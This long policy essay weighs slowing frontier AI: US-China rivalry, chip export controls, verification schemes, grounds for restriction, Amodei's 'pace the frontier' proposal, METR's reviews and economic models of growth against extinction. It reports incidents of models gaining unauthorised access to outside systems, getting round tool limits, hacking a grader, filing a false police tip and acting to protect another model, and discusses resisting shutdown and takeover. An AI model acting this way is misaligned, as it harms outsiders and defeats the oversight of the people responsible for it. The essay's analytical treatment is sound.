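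David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told AI companies to slow themselves down. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, explains that Sacks objects to companies using the government to slow their competitors. But the companies are in much the same position as the United States and China, because one that slows alone may lose customers and researchers to the others while the danger remains. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Anton Leicht argues that if even one major developer does not slow down, "we still face almost as much risk". Sacks was asking the companies for the unilateral restraint that the administration refuses to show towards China.

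Vance's suspicion is reasonable, since market leaders often benefit from rules that burden newcomers. It justifies seeking evidence from people who don't work for the laboratories, but a self-interested warning can still be true.

### What China says and does

Chinese officials rejected the slowdown as well. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI (Forlini, 2026: *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that President Xi Jinping sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and won't ask for American permission to speed up or slow down.

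The essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the slowdown also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Beijing objected to these requests. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof of a pursuit of "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. His objection has force, because a country that expects to be kept behind has little reason to agree to a slowdown.

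China has nevertheless kept talking to the United States about AI. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that agreement as a starting point for wider cooperation. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump dislikes the term AI. The Chinese text used "AI", and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. A Chinese government statement called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing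 AI* (2026).

Before the two leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he aims to keep human judgment "firmly in command". None of these commitments limits the training of new models. An incident channel is useful after something has gone wrong, or when one side misreads the other's actions, but it does not reduce the reward for racing.

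Observers disagree about how much further China would go. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the Chinese government has little willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments, although it has long sought dialogue. Scott Singer, writing with Leicht, thinks the September refusal reflected the rivalry with Washington and that China's position could change as Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models. China's conduct so far fits both views, because a government that would cheat on any agreement would keep racing while America races, and so would a government that would restrain itself if America did.

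### Whether the rival can keep going

Chinese companies could continue without the Americans. At the start of December 2026 their best models were some months behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index. American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, so the full gap is probably wider.

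If the Americans stopped, Chinese developers could therefore probably match today's best models within a year or so. Their speed after that is harder to predict. They would have no leader to learn from and would have to find and pay for the next advances themselves, with far fewer chips than the Americans have. An American halt would probably slow China too, which weakens the claim that Americans would face the same danger either way.

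The United States can affect the speed of China's AI development mainly through chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces US export controls from October 2022, when the Biden administration first restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Later rules covered more products and more Chinese firms. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

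By the end of 2025 Trump had changed course and allowed sales of a stronger chip, the H200. Former national security adviser Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts" because America was giving away its advantage (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The decision is hard to reconcile with the belief that whoever wins AI wins. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Measured in operations per second, where an H200 roughly matches an H100, those orders exceeded OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025. But the orders might not all be filled, and Beijing had signalled that it would make customers keep using Huawei's chips where they could. AI Frontiers suggests tying the quality of exported chips to what Chinese factories can already make, so that America keeps a fixed advantage.

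Chinese laboratories could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in other countries. Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, advanced chips need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. That is one company's forecast about a rule only weeks old, but it suggests that China's pace still depends partly on American decisions.

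The Cairo Review considers the controls a failure, citing DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite them, and China's retaliatory limits on rare earth exports. DeepSeek's success shows that the controls did not keep China out of frontier AI, but we don't know how much faster China would have moved with as many chips as it wanted. It is harder to dismiss the essay's warning that no global safety rules can work without China and that trying to hold China back makes it less likely to take part. The new rule took effect on the second day of the Shenzhen summit.

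### Stopping only if the other side stops

At most, the argument from rivalry shows that a country shouldn't stop alone. A government can offer to restrain its companies if its rival does the same, and to let them resume if the rival cheats. It can then avoid the worst result in the table, as long as it detects cheating early enough.

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes an agreement between the US and China that doesn't depend on trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments needn't agree on privacy, censorship or military use, because neither benefits from losing control of an AI. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models becoming better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in the use of chips. If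 these signs showed that abilities were advancing faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that each country is better off complying.

The weak point in verifying an agreement is detecting cheating before the cheat has gained too much. If AI systems begin to improve their successors quickly, months of undetected work could be decisive. The country that is ahead can tolerate slower detection than the one behind, so China would have reason to demand stricter inspection than America needs. Some warning signs are visible only inside laboratories, where each government would be least willing to admit the other's inspectors.

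### Using a lead to be careful

A country that is ahead could also slow down on its own for as long as its lead lasts. If American companies are six months ahead, they could spend up to six months on extra tests and still release the next model first. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in The Glittering Eye's *Is Artificial Intelligence Like Nuclear Weapons?*, would rather have the United States lead and be able to impose acceptable norms on others than have all nations agree not to proceed.

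This argument is sound only if someone uses the lead to be more careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, how careful a team is depends on how far ahead it is of the next team, whatever that team's nationality. Anthropic may be months ahead of Moonshot but only weeks ahead of OpenAI or Google, so it can't use America's lead over China to slow down unless its American competitors slow down too. That would require an agreement among them or action by the US government, and Trump opposes a slowdown.

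Spies could also erase months of advantage at once by stealing a model's parameters. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs.

Even a secure lead may be dangerous if the rival fears what the leader will do with it. The Cairo Review warns that a government might attack its rival's data centres if it believes the rival is close to a decisive advantage, and that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that Washington use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. In the game, such a threat lowers China's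 payoff from racing. It would also confirm Xiang's complaint unless China could see that accepting the deal would end the pressure.

### Checking agreements through chips

Belfield describes how governments could verify limits on training. The scheme would include advance notice of large runs and regular, anonymised reports to auditors on how the largest data centres use their chips. In one method, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the calculation. Inspectors could then visit the site and check that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

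An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would confirm that each country enforces such rules. Belfield also proposes a treaty under which only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips. A registry would give every chip an identity number and record each change of owner. Countries would have a reason to join because they need the chips.

This incentive weakens as China makes more of its own chips. A registry of Nvidia's products wouldn't include chips that Huawei sells inside China, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. Data centres use the same hardware to train models and serve customers, so a chip being in use is weak evidence of training by itself. An agreement that covered only final training runs would miss most of the research behind a new model. Singer describes the science of verification as nascent and says it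 is not yet clear what is technically possible.

The Glittering Eye objects to the nuclear comparison because nobody can make a bomb in a basement without fissile material, whereas AI has no such barrier. That is true of running an already published model, but much less true of training a new frontier model, which only a few companies can afford.

### Proposals for a pact

Martin Wolf, an economics columnist, argues in The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) for a "technological disarmament pact" between the United States and China, which he says would make everyone feel more secure. His argument fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races partly because it fears being the only one that doesn't. But an AI pact would be harder to verify than missile disarmament, because inspectors can count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them, while anyone who holds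 a model's file can copy it.

More modest proposals would begin with existing talks. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends using them to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, also see many topics for the two countries to discuss, although they think neither is ready to slow down.

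In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker that would seek a global AI deal during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On November 30 he set out the proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for people to be able to intervene in what advanced AI does, for countries to report incidents, and for independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

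As proposed, the compact sets no limit on training, so a country could sign it and keep racing. The compact could still help with a later treaty on training. Incident reports would give governments better evidence of how large the danger is, and independent checks would give inspectors the experience they would need for such a treaty.

The United States may not accept even this. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that, ahead of the G20 summit in Miami in December, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors or court, so enforcement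 would fall to each member's own government, including the two that are racing. Belfield expects that building institutions able to check such promises could take years or decades, while Britain's presidency lasts one year.

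## The case for restricting development

Even if China and the United States could verify limits on AI, each would need a reason to want them. People who call for restriction have very different reasons. Some fear that nobody will be able to control the next models, and others fear that the models will be too useful to criminals. Many are more worried about losing their jobs or having a data centre built near their homes. A law that addresses one of these worries may do nothing about the rest.

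| Ground | Where the harm arises | What it most directly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Inside the laboratory, possibly before any release | Limits on development |
| Misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Wherever someone gets hold of a capable model | Limits on release, and on development if companies can't keep their models from thieves |
| Loss of work | In firms that adopt AI | Rules on use, taxes, help for workers |
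| Concentration of power | In exclusive control of the best models | Competition law, public oversight, sometimes wider access |
| Costs to communities | Around data centres | Planning conditions, local moratoriums |

### Harms that a halt to training would barely reach

People who live near a data centre may face higher electricity bills and constant noise. Their complaint is about the data centre itself and would be the same if it only ran video recommendations. This complaint supports planning rules and charges for grid connections, but neither stops a laboratory from training its model in another county.

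Job loss also depends mainly on how AI is used, because a worker loses a job when an employer installs AI, wherever the model came from. Studies published in 2026 disagree about how much work AI has displaced. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada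 also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The French findings are compatible with the American ones, because a firm can stop recruiting juniors long before its headcount falls. The Canadian study raises doubt about the cause. Firms often cut junior hiring first in a slowdown, and software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so part of the gap may be unrelated to AI.

Even if AI caused all of the job losses, the models responsible already exist. If MacCarthy and Klaus are right that current models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, employers could keep replacing staff for years after the last training run. A halt to development would protect people whose jobs only a better model could do, but wage insurance would do more for those losing work now.

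The risk of concentrated power is a reason to restrict development, but some restrictions could increase that risk. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe an extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do that work, and obeyed nobody else, would not need their consent. More capable models make such a coup easier. But a rule that lets a few licensed laboratories continue would strengthen those laboratories. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power may therefore prefer open-weight models, although these make misuse harder to prevent.

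### Misuse and the reliability of safeguards

A capable model can give one person skills that used to require a team. Companies measure this effect in biology with uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in such trials and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

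Companies block such attempts partly with classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, even though Mowshowitz calls the company's biological filtering "crazy aggressive".

If safeguards such as filters work, a government can control misuse by regulating a model's release. But filters are useless once someone steals or publishes the model's parameters, so the case against *developing* a dangerous model depends largely on whether its owner can keep it secure. A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also help defenders repair them. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed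 up their attacks. The defensive argument is weaker for biology, because developers can send out a software patch in hours but a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

### From capable AI to catastrophe

Loss of control tells most directly against development, because a system that nobody can control may do harm before its developer offers it to anyone. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

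1. Unless someone stops them, companies will build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, including AI research.
2. Training does not reliably give such a system the aims its developers intended, and tests do not reliably reveal the failure.
3. A system with the wrong aims would resist correction and gather resources, on a scale that people could not reverse.
4. At the present pace, developers will build it before they know how to prevent this.
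5. Restriction would reduce the danger by enough to justify its cost.

An AI could resist human control without hating anyone, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and a system can't achieve its aim once people shut it down.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first published in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the six steps of a similar chain probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier steps had come true. Multiplying them gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. The first 40% was for the claim that safe systems would prove much harder to build than dangerous ones that are still attractive to use. Although Carlsmith thought this claim more likely false than true, his overall estimate was still higher than the risk any regulator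 would accept from a power station.

Carlsmith's figure does not show whether restriction would help, which depends partly on whether a halt in one country would just move the training to another.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider catastrophe nearly certain if anyone uses today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost every mental task.

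One argument for restriction starts from the fact that engineers adjust the numbers inside a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the finished numbers well enough to tell what the system is aiming at. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sugar because it supplied energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none. An AI rewarded for pleasing users might likewise, once it had more options, pursue something that only resembled pleasing them during training.

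Engineers usually correct their mistakes and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence, because developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over. In their view, the first real test comes with the first system strong enough to take over, and if developers fail it, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

Many critics disagree at this point. Developers can learn a lot from weaker models if the same faults appear at every level of ability, but much less if those models behave well only because they are weak. No experiment has settled which is true, so the book's argument does not support the near-certainty in its title. A much lower probability of everyone dying could still justify an effective ban.

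Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that forbids frontier AI development everywhere, including in government laboratories. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the book's website, argues that governments already ban chemical weapons and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Building the most advanced AI still takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that inspectors could leave ordinary people alone. The page concedes that meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving.

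The book therefore proposes stopping those improvements too, by making it illegal to publish research into more efficient AI methods. That would affect university departments that have never owned a large computer, and it fits poorly with the promise of an unobtrusive ban.

### Deciding what the law forbids

Superintelligence is a poor legal boundary because nobody can measure it in advance. A law against systems that already surpass people would apply too late, and one against research "on the path to smarter-than-human AI", the website's phrase, might cover most of the field.

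Chips are relatively easy to count. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If Grok 4's training took about 400 million chip-hours, eight such chips would need more than 5,000 years to repeat it. They set the limit this low because they don't know where the danger begins.

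A fixed limit on the computing used for training also weakens as methods improve. Suppose developers each year need only a third as much computing as the year before to reach a given level of ability. If a government capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, then four years later a legal run could produce a model that would originally have needed 3⁴ × 10²⁶ operations, or about 8 × 10²⁷. To keep the same limit on ability, lawmakers would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, until it applied to computers that hospitals and universities own.

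Legislators often draw arbitrary lines, and a speed limit is useful even though driving at 51 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50. But a speed limit doesn't have to be lowered every year to keep the same effect.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, 2026, Amodei, who heads one of the companies that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes using the extra time to make models safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they are.

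One of his reasons is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of this, and that it could advance beyond people's ability to understand and control it.

The other is an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

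Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He argues that one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, arguing that practice on weaker systems won't prepare anyone for the decisive one. If they are right, a slower pace only postpones the catastrophe.

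The plan in Amodei's essay begins with evaluators who work inside each company and have the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to bring in authoritarian ones. Amodei followed the essay with legislative proposals in November.

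Competitors of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered his call to slow AI development the same day. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, also reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call but said the details still needed work. Altman had told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reports that an Anthropic employee had resigned days earlier, accusing industry leaders of "gambling with our lives".

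Musk's record shows that an endorsement commits a person to little. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and founded xAI the same year. As Berkowitz pointed out, the executives had not yet shown that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

David Sacks told the companies to slow themselves down. He said that if they didn't, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour) or an election-season trick.

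In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more detailed case from the other political direction. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, and that every proposal would benefit it. He doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. He argues that if the company's backers paid them well, they would depend on those backers, and if they earned a fifth of what the Anthropic staff around them did, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

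Mowshowitz reproduces safety campaigner Nathan Calvin's list of Anthropic's actions that are hard to reconcile with its warnings. The list includes $500 billion in computing deals and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei conceded some mistakes but defended the overall record, citing decisions that required sacrifices, such as supporting California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. He argued that a company at the frontier has far more influence on its competitors' safety practices. That may be true, but it also means Anthropic will always have a reason not to fall behind.

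The charge of self-interest is strongest against rules that companies write and enforce themselves, and much weaker against prohibition, which would end the leading companies' main business. The charge also applies to companies' reassurances, because a company about to sell shares has a motive to describe its models as safe. Outside evaluators can check such claims, but only with what the companies let them see.

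### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied the pace of AI development at Anthropic in the autumn. Most of the staff involved judged that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) puts the pace at twice that of the year before.

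In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

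At double the pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. What happens next depends on how much each advance speeds up the following one. If every year's worth of progress doubled the pace again, the next ones would take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, and the endless series would fit into a single year. If each raised the pace by the same fixed amount, they would take 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and progress would keep accelerating, but the total time would grow without limit. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress in either case. One measurement of roughly double the pace isn't enough to tell which series Anthropic is on, but it supports Amodei's claim that the process has started.

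### Models that went beyond their instructions

Several incidents in 2026 bear on whether training gives models the aims their developers intended. In one, Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

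Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. After discovering the fourth, it scanned about 481 million and found no others as serious.

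Neither four in 481 million nor nine in 43 is the rate of such harm in ordinary use. The first figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model had no opportunity to do such harm in most of those transcripts. The second comes from a hacking test in which it had an unusually good opportunity.

A model that acts as if it is in a simulation may attack a real company by mistake. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back. Misconfiguration explains the British test less well, since nobody there had accidentally connected the model to the internet.

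On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

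Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

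The incidents fall far short of a takeover, and none shows a model with a lasting plan of its own. In staged scenarios, researchers have found behaviour that comes closer. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes cases in which a model acted against a user's instructions for reasons of its own, such as protecting another model. The same post reports substantial progress in reducing blackmail, which frontier models had resorted to in earlier experiments.

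Many of the real incidents happened during testing or inside the company, so a law that applied only when a company offered a model to the public would not have covered them. This is the best reason to think that loss of control is a risk during development and not just after deployment.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A model is misaligned when its aims differ from those its developers intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that the company's defences would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Even so, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

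In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They place less weight on the company's safeguards and training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

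The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

A safety argument that depends on models being weak stops being valid as they improve. If Anthropic improves its models twice as fast, its safety researchers have half as long to find a better argument. This is a good reason to slow development, but it supports prohibition only if one also believes that the researchers would fail even with more time.

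### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform society much as electricity and the internet did, and they reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might take over. In a slide presentation of the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its development into products and its spread through society. A model can do very well in tests long before anyone builds a useful product from it, and a hospital may then take years to change how its staff work.

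This slow spread affects the risk of catastrophe because an AI needs power as well as intelligence to do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less important ones. Until then, people can restrict its permissions, monitor it and switch it off. They prefer policies that build resilience, such as better cybersecurity, to limits on who may build AI. They fear such limits would concentrate power and leave society with fewer defenders.

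*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will remain like earlier technologies. Laboratories can use a new model for AI research as soon as they have trained it, so slow adoption in hospitals does little to delay recursive self-improvement. The agents in the OpenAI incident also gained access that nobody had decided to give them.

The same incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. A misconfigured connection is an ordinary security failure with an ordinary remedy, and Anthropic did not have to stop training to cut off live web access. Their position is strong as long as such remedies work on the next model, but METR could not confirm that they would.

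A government could accept their view and still restrict particular uses of AI. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes, labour displacement and environmental damage.

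## Economic models of growth against catastrophe

A government may believe that frontier AI could make people much richer but could also kill them all. To weigh these outcomes, economists ask how much income people would give up for a slightly lower chance of dying. Transport ministries use the same method to decide whether a safer junction is worth the money. Economists who apply it to AI have reached conclusions ranging from stopping immediately to accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Much of the difference comes from one assumption about the value of extra wealth.

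### Jones's stopping rule

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that speeds up economic growth but might end humanity in any year that people run it. The model has five quantities:

- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person while the AI runs.
- *δ* is the chance of extinction in each of those years.
- *T* is the number of years that society runs the AI.
- *c* is consumption per person, set at 1 today.
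- *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

Running the AI for *T* years raises consumption to e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount every year.

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. One more year of AI costs each person *δ* × *v*(*c*) in expected loss of life and brings a gain of *g*. Society should therefore keep going until

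*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*.

The value of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar does less for them.

If growth is 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10. Under log utility, where every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, *v*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*. This reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4 and people are about 55 times richer, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so it is best to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in living standards. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below the starting value of 6 for *v*(*c*), and society should never start.

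Jones deliberately chose an optimistic figure of 10% growth. Since *v* is 6 today, starting makes sense only if the extra growth is more than six times the yearly risk. British firms expect AI to add 0.9 percentage points a year, which would justify a yearly extinction risk of up to 0.15%. Their current gain of about 0.15 points would justify a risk of only 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

### The value of being richer

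Log utility has no ceiling, so enough money can compensate for almost any danger. Economists use a number, *γ*, to describe how quickly extra money loses its value. Log utility is the case *γ* = 1, and at higher *γ* extra money loses its value faster.

At *γ* = 2, well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. The value of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop running the AI at that point, after four and a half years and a total risk of 4%. At *γ* = 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

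A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society introduces the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| *γ* | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings unlimited wealth at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
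| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth raises well-being from 6 to 7, which would justify a one-in-seven risk, about 14%, if people would otherwise stay as they are. But ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway, which at these rates halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. When *γ* is 2 or 3, this makes far more difference than unlimited wealth, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does. At those values, the case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth, and it requires a medical advance far beyond anything AI has yet produced.

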